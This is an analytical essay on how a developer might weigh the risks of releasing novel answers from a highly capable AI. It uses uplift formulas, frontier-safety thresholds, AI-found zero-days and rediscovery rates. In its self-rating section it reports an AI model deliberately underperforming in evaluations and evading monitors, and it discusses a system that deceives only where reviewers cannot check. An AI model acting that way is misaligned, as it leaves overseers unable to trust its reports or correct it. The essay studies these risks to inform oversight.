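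The objection is probably right that most of the value lies in answers that are new to everyone, since one new cancer treatment could be worth more than a million fractions lessons. But most answers would not be new in that sense. A system that knew more medicine than any doctor would also be the best doctor available to people with ordinary illnesses, and a good tutor for a child learning fractions, and those answers are already in textbooks. Many other answers would be unpublished but easy to derive. Nobody has published the reason one company's payroll program crashes on the last day of the month, but a competent programmer could find it in an afternoon. A developer can check the availability of all these answers in the usual way.

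A list of known dangers that names particular substances or software flaws misses anything invented after it was written. OpenAI's Model Spec instead bans any step towards creating certain kinds of weapon, which covers new methods as well as known ones. A list of harms like this is much harder to get around than a list of dangerous facts, but it fails when the harm is of a new kind or when reviewers don't realise that an answer leads to a listed one.

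The test can allow the release of an answer that is new to everyone, because it measures uplift, which depends on more than availability. In the simple version of the formula, the uplift is c × (1 − q), where c is an attacker's chance of success with the information and q is the chance of finding it elsewhere. For a new answer, q is zero, so the uplift is c. A new theorem about the spacing of prime numbers gives an attacker almost no chance of hurting anyone, so its uplift is close to zero. The uplift from a new weapon design could be large.

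The objection does point to a real difficulty, though. When q is close to 1, a developer can release an answer without knowing much about c or the severity of the harm, S, unless the worst case is extreme. When q is zero, the developer has to estimate both for an answer nobody has seen before.

New answers are also worth more to honest people, who couldn't have got them elsewhere either. Let qₐ be the chance that an attacker would have found the information anyway, qₕ the same chance for an honest user, and b the benefit if honest users would otherwise go without. The developer should share the answer when

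c × (1 − qₐ) × S < b × (1 − qₕ).

If attackers and honest users are equally likely to find the information, the two brackets cancel and leave c × S < b. Novelty then doesn't change which decision is right, but it does change how much is lost by making the wrong one. When both chances are 0.9, the loss is only a tenth of what it would be if both were zero. Attackers search more persistently than honest users, which favours sharing public information, but this makes no difference when no amount of searching would find the answer.

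### A control group that scores zero

Suppose ten volunteers with a library and ten with a superintelligent AI try to prove a theorem that no one has proved before. Nobody in the first group succeeds, and everyone in the second does. The ratio of the second group's success rate to the first's is 100 per cent divided by zero, which is undefined. If the task were instead to design an unprecedented weapon, the success rates would be the same and the ratio would again be undefined.

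Statisticians sometimes get around a zero by adding half a success and half a failure to each group. The ratio then becomes

(10.5/11) ÷ (0.5/11) = 21.

With a hundred people in each group, the ratio would be 201. That is an almost tenfold increase from recruiting more volunteers, and the ratio is the same for the theorem as for the weapon. Every new answer of any kind would exceed a warning level such as the ratio of 2 that Anthropic once used. Using the difference between the groups avoids the division by zero, but the difference is 100 percentage points for both the theorem and the weapon.

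The trouble is that this trial counts knowing the answer as success. If researchers could count the harm instead, they would find that people with the proof cause no more deaths than people without it. The difference would be zero for the theorem and, for the weapon, whatever chance the new design gives an attacker. (The ratio would still be undefined in both cases, which is another reason to use differences.)

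Researchers can't count real deaths, but they can give both groups a harmless stand-in for the attacker's goal, rather than asking them to find a particular piece of information. The control group can use any known method to reach it. If most of the control group succeeds without the new answer, the answer adds little, however original it is.

### The library and the ideal reasoner

The test can also become useless if the baseline is too weak or too strong. If the baseline is a library, which contains no new answers, the answerer provides all of the information in every new answer. If the baseline is an ideal reasoner, which immediately draws every conclusion that follows from public facts, almost nothing the answerer says provides any uplift. The ideal reasoner already knows every theorem that follows from published axioms and every weapon that follows from published physics. Only an observation,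 such as a measurement nobody else has made, could tell it anything new, and an answerer without a laboratory can't offer many of those. In patent law, Abbott similarly predicts that every invention will become obvious to a sufficiently capable machine.

Real attackers are somewhere in between, because they can reason but have limited time and ability. One of the threat scenarios in Meta's framework gives an unusually concrete limit. It applies when AI can find and exploit flaws in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more, on average, to find, and can do so for significantly less time or money. With a limit like this, we can measure how much a new answer adds by how long experts would need to find it. An answer that would take them five weeks adds less than one that would take thirty years, even though neither turns up in a search.

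A month of expert work shows that an answer is new, but a harmless theorem can take a month too. To judge whether the answer is dangerous, the developer needs a separate estimate of what people could already do without it.

### Old and new information, old and new harm

An attacker may be able to cause the same harm without the information, by some other route that succeeds with probability r. An attacker with time for one attempt will choose the better route, so if the answer is new to everyone, p₁ is the larger of c and r, and p₀ is r. The uplift is c − r, or zero if the other route is at least as good.

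A burglar who can break a window gets into a certain kind of house 95 per cent of the time. A newly discovered way to open the front door works 97 per cent of the time, so it raises the success rate by 2 percentage points. If the same discovery worked equally well on a bank vault that burglars currently get into once in a thousand attempts, it would raise the rate by almost 97 points. The method is new in both cases, but it adds little for the house because burglars could already get in easily.

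The table extends this to published information. Its percentages are invented and give one malicious person's chance of causing the harm, first without the answer and then with it.

| | A harm this person could already cause | A harm that was out of this person's reach |
|---|---|---|
| **Published information** | How burglars force a common lock: 40% → 41% | A way to try well-known software weaknesses on every company in a country at once: 1% → 20% |
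| **New information** | An undiscovered way to open the same lock: 40% → 42% | An undiscovered flaw in a well-protected system that every hospital in a country uses: 0.1% → 30% |

A developer who looked only at availability would share everything in the top row and withhold everything in the bottom row. One who compared outcomes, using the 5-point limit from the earlier example, would share the left column and withhold the right. They would disagree about two of the four answers, because the first would withhold a lock trick that hardly matters and release a plan for attacking thousands of companies on the grounds that each weakness in it is public. Most of what people hope to learn from a superintelligent answerer, such as the theorem, isn't in the table because it has no serious harmful use.

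Recent cyberattacks show that attackers can do plenty of damage with old information. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen AI-assisted attacks rise markedly since September. According to the agency, none of the weaknesses these attackers exploit are new, and the tools their AI agents use offer nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The speed, scale, persistence and cost of the attacks have changed. Each break-in belongs in the top left of the table, but enough of them at once would belong in the top right.

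The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, made a similar point in a speech covered by Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. He blamed the coming risk on long-tolerated vulnerabilities that attackers can now discover and exploit at a previously unimaginable scale, and said it was "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". This is fairly good evidence against treating novelty as a measure of danger. It is weaker evidence that new flaws are harmless, since victims are less likely to notice an attack through an unknown flaw.

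Comparing outcomes works only if the developer describes them at the right level of detail. "Theft" is too broad, because a method that lets one person rob a thousand banks would count as an old harm. "Entering a house by this method" is too narrow, because every new method would count as a new harm and the original objection would apply again. The net-new conditions of OpenAI and Meta are sensible because they specify the actor, the scale and the cost but not the method. A developer should probably add the chance of being caught, because a way of opening locks that leaves no marks may tempt people who would never break a window.

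The verdict on a new route to an old harm can also change if the old route is blocked. Suppose that two years after the developer publishes the lock trick, locksmiths find a way to stop burglars forcing the lock. The chance of getting in without the trick falls from 40 per cent to 5, while people who know it still succeed 42 per cent of the time. The uplift has grown from 2 percentage points to 37, and the developer can't take the answer back. So when a new answer offers another route to an old harm, the developer should consider whether defenders are close to blocking the existing routes.

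### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some new answers might be so dangerous that one release would be a catastrophe. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or shades of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody can put a ball back, because nobody can un-invent a technology.

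Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, governments have limited power to stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy a great deal if they could. The number of people able to use a discovery therefore matters as much as its destructive power.

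Bostrom's best-known example is an alternative history in which physicists discover that anyone can release nuclear energy with simple, easily available materials. Nuclear weapons actually need materials that are very hard to make, but he points out that nobody could have been sure of that before scientists worked out the physics. The people who asked the first questions about the atom were not asking for a weapon. A reviewer who read only their questions would have had no reason to stop them, so someone has to review the answers as well.

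The outcome comparison gives a clear result for an answer like that. Releasing it would raise the chance that a lone individual destroys a city from close to zero to substantial, and no plausible benefit would justify a risk of such severe harm. This is the most extreme case in the bottom-right cell of the table, and the comparison works as long as the reviewers recognise how dangerous the answer is.

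They would have to recognise it nearly every time. Suppose one new answer in a million is a black ball and the answerer produces a million new answers a year. With no review, the chance that at least one black ball gets out in the first year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

If reviewers catch 99 per cent of them, the chance falls to about 1 per cent a year, or nearly 10 per cent over a decade. Even with such a good review process, that risk is intolerable for a civilisation. The numbers are made up, and the true share of black balls could be zero. Bostrom presents the idea as a hypothesis, and humans have made very many discoveries without being destroyed by one. That record is only somewhat reassuring, because if a discovery had destroyed us, nobody would be left to notice. If the urn does contain black balls, a machine that draws from it much faster would be likely to reach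 one sooner.

Withholding every new answer also carries risk, because some would protect people against other discoveries, including ones that rivals or hostile states might make. Bostrom favours speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Protection counts towards the benefit in the formula, so a developer who counts only the convenience of honest users will withhold too much.

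### How thresholds treat novel threats

Developers' thresholds for whole models have already shifted partly from information towards outcomes. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and in May it revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The July changelog lists no further change to that threshold, so the current wording presumably dates from May.

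Under the current wording, Anthropic considers whether a model can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. The model would have to take a team from design to deployment of weapons that could have consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The team might have, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top international programmes. The 2025 threshold instead concerned how much a model improves a weapons programme.

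Nobody has published the design of a weapon that does not exist yet, so a control group that can only search for it will score zero. But a team without the model might still recruit a specialist who could design it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team has a 2 per cent chance of recruiting one and that a team with a specialist succeeds a quarter of the time. Then p₀, the chance of success without the model, is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.5 per cent. If the model is as good as the specialist, p₁, the chance of success with it, is 25 per cent and the uplift is 24.5 points. An evaluator can estimate all of this without knowing what the weapon is.

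A superintelligent model, however, would be better than every specialist, so it would cross this measure's threshold once and stay across it. Crossing it shows that the model needs strong safeguards, but not which of its new answers the developer should share. For models past this point, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses. It also plans to identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting them early. These steps are reasonable, but they still leave someone to decide whether to share each new answer.

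OpenAI divides its thresholds by whether the threat has a precedent. "High" models significantly increase existing risks, while "Critical" models create a real chance of severe harm through a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". In biology, OpenAI measures the "High" threshold against a 2021 baseline but sets no baseline for "Critical". A model can reach "Critical" by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat or, when connected to suitable equipment, by producing a known or new one from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI notes that past experience may not be enough for such risks, and that it may need significant safeguards against harms that have never happened.

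Leaving out the baseline makes sense if nobody could have created the threat before, since p₀ would be close to zero in any year. The word "enable" still implies a counterfactual comparison, because a model doesn't enable experts to do what they could already do without it. OpenAI's reasoning about cyberattacks is even closer to the availability test. OpenAI considers novel operations among the most serious threats because they are "unpredictable and scarce". If a new method is dangerous partly because few people have it, giving it to many people is a large part of the harm.

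Meta's framework makes the most allowance for ignorance. A model can reach its "critical" level by introducing "novel catastrophic risks whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". Most thresholds require evidence that a model is dangerous, but this clause lets Meta act because it can't tell how dangerous the model is. However, the clause is part of Meta's older "uniquely enable" test, and the framework covers only outcomes for which someone can identify a causal pathway and a scenario to simulate. That excludes dangers nobody has imagined, as Meta admits in a footnote about "unknown unknowns". The clause is therefore better suited to recognised dangers of unknown size.

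### New security knowledge from Astra

In cybersecurity, models already find vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. OpenAI's Astra models are the best-documented case. In early August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development to strengthen safeguards, then released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

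A model can reach the cyber threshold in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and turn them into working attacks, without human intervention. Or it can plan and carry out new strategies against well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day if the software's maintainers don't know about it and so have had no time to fix it. A zero-day counts here as new information, at least to the public.

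OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows why it is hard to test for new knowledge. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark that requires models to turn known flaws into working attacks. But a model's training data may have included accounts of those flaws, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two zero-days that were not part of it. These are better evidence of discovery than the perfect score because no account of them had been published. In separate assessments led by experts, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

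Outside testers found large gains too, but also limits. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that evaluates AI security, describes tests on real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 per cent on easy challenges, 30 per cent on medium ones and 39 per cent on hard ones, compared with 14, 15 and 17 per cent for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, "Elite". The older model did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, so the labels may not reflect how difficult the challenges are for AI models.

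In December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The institute's earlier test, which a model first completed in April, simulated a small, weakly defended network. The new network has stronger protections, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. The accompanying paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), says the aim was to test whether models can find and exploit a route by themselves. The testers therefore had no prepared solution to compare with the models' work, and learned from the models how their own network could fail.

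The result has important limits. The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the public versions would behave differently. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A way into one simulated network is also a modest discovery, new in the same way as the cause of the payroll crash, although it takes much more skill to find.

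How much harm such discoveries add depends on who gets them. Some governments already find or buy zero-days, so another one may give them a new route to something they can already do. A small criminal group may never have had one, and the same flaw could let it attack a hospital or a power company for the first time. A single zero-day can therefore belong in the left column of the table for one actor and the right column for another, so a developer can't classify it by looking at the flaw alone.

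A new answer in security is also unusually easy to check quickly and safely. A tester can run the attack on a copy of the software to see whether it works, and the maintainers can then confirm the flaw and write a fix.

### Judging an answer nobody understands

To compare outcomes, a reviewer has to know what an answer would let people do. A superintelligent answerer could write a thousand-page design in a field with no human experts, and a reviewer who can't follow the design can't estimate c or S. A reviewer can safely run a new attack on a spare computer, but the only direct way to see how dangerous a new organism is might be to make it.

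In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom suggests that even an untrustworthy oracle could be useful for questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to verify, as in much of mathematics. But verifying that an answer is correct doesn't show whether it is safe to release. A computer could confirm every step of a proof that a method factors large numbers quickly, without giving any sign that people could use the method to break much of the encryption that protects banks and private messages. Confirming that a weapon design would work makes it more dangerous to release.

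Experts sometimes fail to foresee the uses of their own subject. In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would for many years. Physicists were already discussing nuclear bombs, which release energy as relativity describes, and number theory later became the basis of widely used codes. Hardy understood number theory about as well as anyone alive, so a reviewer who barely follows an answer will probably be worse at predicting its uses.

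The developer could have the answerer rate its own answers. The answerer would understand them better than anyone else, and it could estimate how attackers would use each one and what they would do without it. If it were honest, it might be the first assessor able to estimate p₁ − p₀ well. But the developer would have to trust the rating most in the cases where no human could check it.

A good record on easier cases doesn't show that a system is honest, because a deceptive system could give the same ratings as an honest one wherever reviewers can check and differ only where they can't. Reviewers could mix in dangerous answers that they already understand and see whether the system flags them. This would catch a careless or clumsy system, but it is much less likely to catch one that can work out which answers the reviewers understand.

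There is already some evidence that models can hide what they can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It was also less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. These results show an ability rather than a tendency, because they came mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and in OpenAI's other tests Astra respected safety restrictions better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. The ability is still worrying for self-rating, since a developer who can't detect deliberate underperformance can't use a low danger rating as proof of low danger.

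In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without having goals in it, and so has less reason to deceive. One part generates theories to explain observations, and another uses those theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to represent uncertainty explicitly, so that the system gives probabilities instead of sounding sure when several theories fit the evidence. They suggest it could also act as a guardrail for other AI systems by estimating the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, so that risky actions can be blocked.

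The same approach could apply to answers, with publication as the proposed action. A system without goals would have no motive to disguise a weapon as a treatment, which would remove the most serious reason to distrust its ratings. Developers would first have to build such a system and show that training had not given it goals by accident. Its estimates could still be wrong. It could learn to forecast the weather by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened, but nobody can check its estimates for a new kind of catastrophe that way. Its answers would also be no less dangerous, because it would still explain how to build a weapon to anyone allowed to ask.

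A second system could check the answerer's ratings, but it may miss the same dangers if its developers trained it on similar data. If it is much less capable than the answerer, it has the same difficulty as the human reviewers.

To explain to reviewers why it rated an innocent-looking theorem as dangerous, the answerer would have to describe the attack the theorem makes possible, and that explanation could do more harm if leaked than the theorem would. Giving only a number would reveal far less, but the reviewers couldn't check it. The person who asked can infer even from a refusal that there is something to find.

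## Estimating how soon others would find it

New knowledge isn't available elsewhere at first, but others may find it later. Another laboratory could find the same software flaw next month, or a mathematician could prove the same theorem in ten years. A developer can therefore ask when others would have the knowledge instead of whether they have it now.

### The rediscovery rate

The simplest model assumes that others are equally likely to find the answer in any given week, however long they have already been looking. Let r be the rediscovery rate, the yearly rate at which others would independently find it. The chance that at least one of them has found it after t years is

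q(t) = 1 − e^(−rt).

This follows from dividing the t years into n short steps. The chance that nobody finds the answer in one step is about 1 − rt/n, so the chance that nobody finds it in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−rt) as the steps get shorter. The lead time, or how long the developer stays ahead, averages 1/r years. The rate can be larger than 1. At r = 2, others would find the answer twice a year on average, and the chance that someone finds it within a year is 86 per cent.

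In the earlier formula, the uplift from an answer was c × (1 − q), where c is an attacker's chance of success with the information. For an attacker who strikes t years from now, the uplift is c × e^(−rt). At r = 2, the uplift after a year is only 14 per cent of c, because others will probably have found the answer by then. At r = 0.059, it is still 94 per cent of c.

The rate r shows how much time is at stake, but it doesn't distinguish a cure from a weapon. With r = 0.5, publishing either one makes it available two years sooner on average. If the cure would save 10,000 lives a year, publishing it saves 20,000 lives. The developer still has to compare outcomes. Delay is especially valuable when the discovery is dangerous, because defenders can use the time to prepare.

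### A defence that takes three months

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in software that hospitals use, and the software's maker needs three months to fix it. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) studied 1,417 flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys newly found flaws and reports them to software makers. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year since 2016, so a three-month delay is realistic.

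If the developer tells only the maker, the main danger is that somebody else finds the flaw before the fix is ready.

| Rediscovery rate r | Average lead time | Found by others within a year | Found by others within three months | Average days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 17 years | 5.7% | 1.5% | 0.7 |
| 0.22 | 4.5 years | 20% | 5% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 months | 86% | 39% | 19 |

The last column gives the average number of days between someone else's discovery and the fix, counting cases in which nobody else finds the flaw first as zero. For a fix that takes D years, the formula is D − (1 − e^(−rD))/r. Publishing the flaw at once would expose hospitals for all 91 days. Even at r = 2, when others find the flaw before the fix in 39 per cent of cases, keeping quiet removes about four-fifths of that exposure. A high rate of rediscovery is therefore a weaker argument for publishing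 than it sounds.

The table also treats everyone who finds the flaw as an attacker. Some would instead report it to the maker, so the rate for attackers alone is lower than r.

### Rates from software flaws

The two lower rates come from studies published in 2017. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart, examined 207 flaws that a private group had found and kept secret over 14 years. According to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, the risk of independent discovery was 5.7 per cent within one year and less than 1 per cent within 90 days, and 40 per cent of the flaws became public over the life of the collection. A yearly chance P corresponds to r = −ln(1 − P), so 5.7 per cent gives r = 0.059.

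In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used public records of 2,679 mostly high-severity flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL to count those that at least two different parties had reported. The first version, from July 2017, put the yearly share at 15 to 20 per cent. People still quote that range, but it is too high for most of the software in the study. Some of the apparent duplicates in Chrome's records were flaws that Google's automated testing system had found twice or that one person had reported twice. The researchers rechecked the data and, in the October version, revised the share to 12.7 per cent overall, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14.0 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android. Those last three figures correspond to rates between 0.11 and 0.25, so r = 0.22 is near the top of the range.

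The two studies differ partly because they looked at different flaws. The group in the RAND study presumably kept flaws that were useful for breaking into systems and hard for others to find, while Herr and colleagues included any serious flaw that someone reported. They also cite figures from Bugcrowd, which runs programmes that pay people to find flaws. Others rediscovered the most severe flaws reported there 16.9 per cent of the time and the next most severe 28.1 per cent.

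The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart could see a rediscovery only when the flaw became public, so they would have missed a foreign intelligence agency that found the same flaw and kept quiet. The blogger hboeck objects that nobody could know the true rate without seeing what every other group held. Herr and colleagues counted any two independent reports of the same flaw, but they too missed finders who stayed silent, and some of their records were incomplete. For example, two teams found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records list only one. Both studies therefore probably underestimate rediscovery. The RAND rate is likely the better guide to flaws that only a very capable system could find, as long as only humans are looking for them.

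### Why one rate does not fit

Rediscoveries did not arrive at a constant rate in either study. Given Android's yearly figure of 21.9 per cent, a constant rate would produce 6 per cent after three months, but Herr and colleagues found 20.2 per cent. For Chrome it would produce 2.8 per cent, and they found 9.5 per cent. Part of the reason is that people stop reporting a flaw once a fix is public, so the records miss later rediscoveries. That explains why the curve flattens but not why it starts so steeply. For the RAND data, a constant rate overestimates rediscovery, since a yearly 5.7 per cent would lead to about 56 per cent over 14 years and the observed figure was 40 per cent.

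A likely explanation is that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Suppose that a fifth of flaws have r = 10 and the rest have r = 0.02. The model then predicts that other people will find 19 per cent of the flaws within three months and 22 per cent within a year, which is close to the Android results. The average lead time in this mixture is 40 years, but that average is useless for planning because other people find a fifth of the flaws after only about five weeks on average.

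If a fix takes three months, a developer would do better to use the three-month figures directly. They suggest a 10 to 20 per cent risk that someone else will find a flaw like those in Chrome and Android in that time, instead of the 5 per cent in the table. If nobody else has found the flaw after a year, it is probably hard to find, and the developer can expect a longer lead from then on.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of flaw it has should average the probabilities, not the rates. If r is equally likely to be 0.02 or 2, the chance that others find the flaw within five years is about 55 per cent. Putting the average rate of 1.01 into the formula would give 99 per cent.

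### Different AI systems, same flaws

Both studies describe a time when people found flaws with much simpler tools. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a software developer, on the security mailing list for the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Tarreau said the list had gone from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day over the two years to April 2026, and that most of the new reports were correct. Different people were also sending duplicate reports of the same flaw every day, which he said had never happened before.

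Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel project, complained that different people were finding the same things with the same tools. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, the project's new documentation includes a warning that flaws found with AI surface among several researchers at once, often on the same day. Lbath and colleagues report that Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any such flaw as public. In the model's terms, the maintainers are assuming r is high enough to make the lead time close to zero.

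We can't calculate a rate from these complaints by busy people, because nobody knows how many AI-found flaws had only one finder. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test, *HoF-Bench*. They took 95 real flaws that their company's AI system had found in eight open-source projects, and gave the vulnerable code four times to each of ten cheaper models, five of them open-weight. Another AI model graded the reports without being shown which model had written them, and gave credit only when a report identified the same mistake, cause and consequence.

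Individual models found between 40 and 68 per cent of the flaws. Twelve passes split among three inexpensive models found 70 of the 95 for $66, less than a dollar per flaw. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, which was an important advantage. The company, AISLE, also sells such systems and chose the flaws. Public accounts of the flaws may also have been in the models' training data.

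The success rate in a test like this helps estimate how often others would find the flaw. If people search a piece of software n times a year and each search has a chance m of finding the flaw, the expected number of discoveries per year is r = n × m. With m = 0.5, four searches a year give r = 2. Without a hint about where to look, m might be one in a thousand, but r would still be 2 with 2,000 searches a year, which is not many for popular software.

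The AISLE results also suggest that some flaws are much harder to find than others. With some background information about the code, the ten models found 54 per cent of the flaws on average. If their successes had been independent, the expected number of flaws found by all ten would have been about 0.2, and the expected number missed by all ten would have been even smaller. In fact, 21 flaws were found by all ten models and 11 by none. Nine of those 11 were in infrastructure software written in C, where the evidence for a flaw is often scattered across many files. A developer whose system finds a flaw like one of the 21 should assume that others will find it soon. Cheap rival models might not find a flaw like one of the 11 for years.

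### What raises the rate

How soon others would find the same knowledge depends most on how soon a rival system of similar strength arrives. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models took about 10 to 14 months to match the first systems that could find and confirm flaws without human help, and benchmark results suggest a gap of about eight months. In one faster case, the Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight GLM 5.3 four months after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. On a test of flaws in web browsers, GLM 5.3 produced a complete working attack in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview.

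The rate r jumps when a rival model is released. Suppose r is 0.059 a year until an equally capable open-weight model comes out after eight months, and 2 a year from then on. If a defence takes three months, there is a 1.5 per cent chance that others make the discovery before the defence is ready. If it takes a year, the chance is 51 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent at the original rate. The rate also depends on how many people are searching. From January to October 2026, public records of software flaws credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier, and most of the credits went to people who had never received one before.

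Shared training data may also raise r, because systems that learned from the same material are likely to find the same things. The extreme case is two people using the same model. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), 85 per cent of the known flaws that a model found turned up in all five of its identical scans. Different models also overlapped heavily in the AISLE test, where one pass from each of the four best models found an expected 68 flaws, compared with 65 from four passes by the best single model. It isn't clear how much of this overlap comes from training and how much from some flaws being easier to find. Either way, the first similar rival raises r considerably, but the next nine may add little.

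Hints about where to look raise r. Herr and colleagues point out that Heartbleed went undiscovered for three years before two teams found it within days of each other. At a rate of one discovery every three years, the chance of a second within a week of the first would have been about 0.6 per cent. Herr and colleagues looked at thousands of flaws, so this could have been luck, but a shared cause such as a new tool or sudden interest in that code seems more likely. Sometimes the hint is just the knowledge that an answer exists, which the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment had from the start. A developer's announcement can give a rival the same advantage.

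Hints can also go unused for years. Two critical flaws in PHP, a language that many websites run on, caused alarm in October 2026. Greig (2026) reported in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that the history of one went back to a security audit in 2024. The project had struggled to agree on a fix. Lbath and colleagues write that three parties then reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and that attempts to exploit it began before the planned announcement. Taken alone, two rediscoveries in six weeks would imply r ≈ 17, but people noticed the case because of the coincidence, so it is weak evidence about typical flaws.

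A lead can end through theft as well as rediscovery. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and criminals used one of the flaws those tools exploited in the WannaCry attack of 2017. A developer should therefore add the yearly rate of leaks to r. If r is 0.059, adding a leak rate of 0.1 reduces the average lead time from 17 years to about six.

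Meta's framework sets its limit at flaws that human experts would need a month or more to find. This limit measures the effort needed to find a flaw, which differs from r. A team that would need a month on average has a discovery rate of 12 a year while it is searching. If ten such teams each spend 1 per cent of their time on the software, r is 1.2 and the average lead time is ten months. If only one team does, the average lead time is more than eight years. The flaw is equally hard to find in both cases, so a developer who uses Meta's limit also has to find out how many people are looking.

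### Simultaneous discovery in science

Most of what people would ask a superintelligent system doesn't concern software flaws, so rates for science in general would be useful. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). They argued that once a culture has the necessary earlier knowledge and enough able people, somebody will take the next step. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), arguing that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern. He thought many discoveries seem to have a single author only because other scientists drop their work when they see the result in print.

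Lists of discoveries that people made twice are good evidence that r is well above zero for much of science. But they don't give a usable number, because they leave out discoveries made only once and so have no denominator. Historians also disagree about whether two people found the same thing.

A statistical model can fill in part of the gap. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared discoverers to blindfolded people picking apples, where several may reach for the same apple and nobody touches some of the others. Merton's collection contained 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. On Price's model, those last two numbers imply an average of about 0.85 discoverers per possible discovery, and 37 per cent of the discoveries made would have been made more than once. That percentage can't be turned into a rate because it doesn't specify a period, and a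 discoverer's rivals may have been days or decades behind.

Merton recorded the intervals between independent discoveries of the same thing. About a fifth were within a year, and about a third were ten years or more. If rediscovery happened at a constant rate and a third of cases took at least ten years, only about 10 per cent would fall within the first year, so science seems to have the same mixture of easy and hard cases as software. The long intervals are also unusual, because people normally learn of a discovery once it is published and so can't make it independently. They tend to involve overlooked work, such as Mendel's on heredity.

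Secret discoveries are better evidence, because nobody else can read about them and stop looking. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised a method of public-key encryption in 1973, and three researchers in the United States published essentially the same method in 1977. By 1974, IBM's cryptographers knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and outsiders published it around 1990. The lead times were four and sixteen years, an average of ten, which gives r = 0.1, close to the rate for Chrome. Two cases are far too few to rely on, and we know about them only because the secrets came out.

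### When no rival is comparable

All of these estimates take rates from a group of similar searchers. Meta similarly compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models, both its own and other companies', to anticipate the risks. A superintelligent system far ahead of every other system would have no reference class. Human rates would be of little use, because many of its answers would be ones that no human team would have reached. Nor could anyone run ten rival systems on the same problem to see how many succeed.

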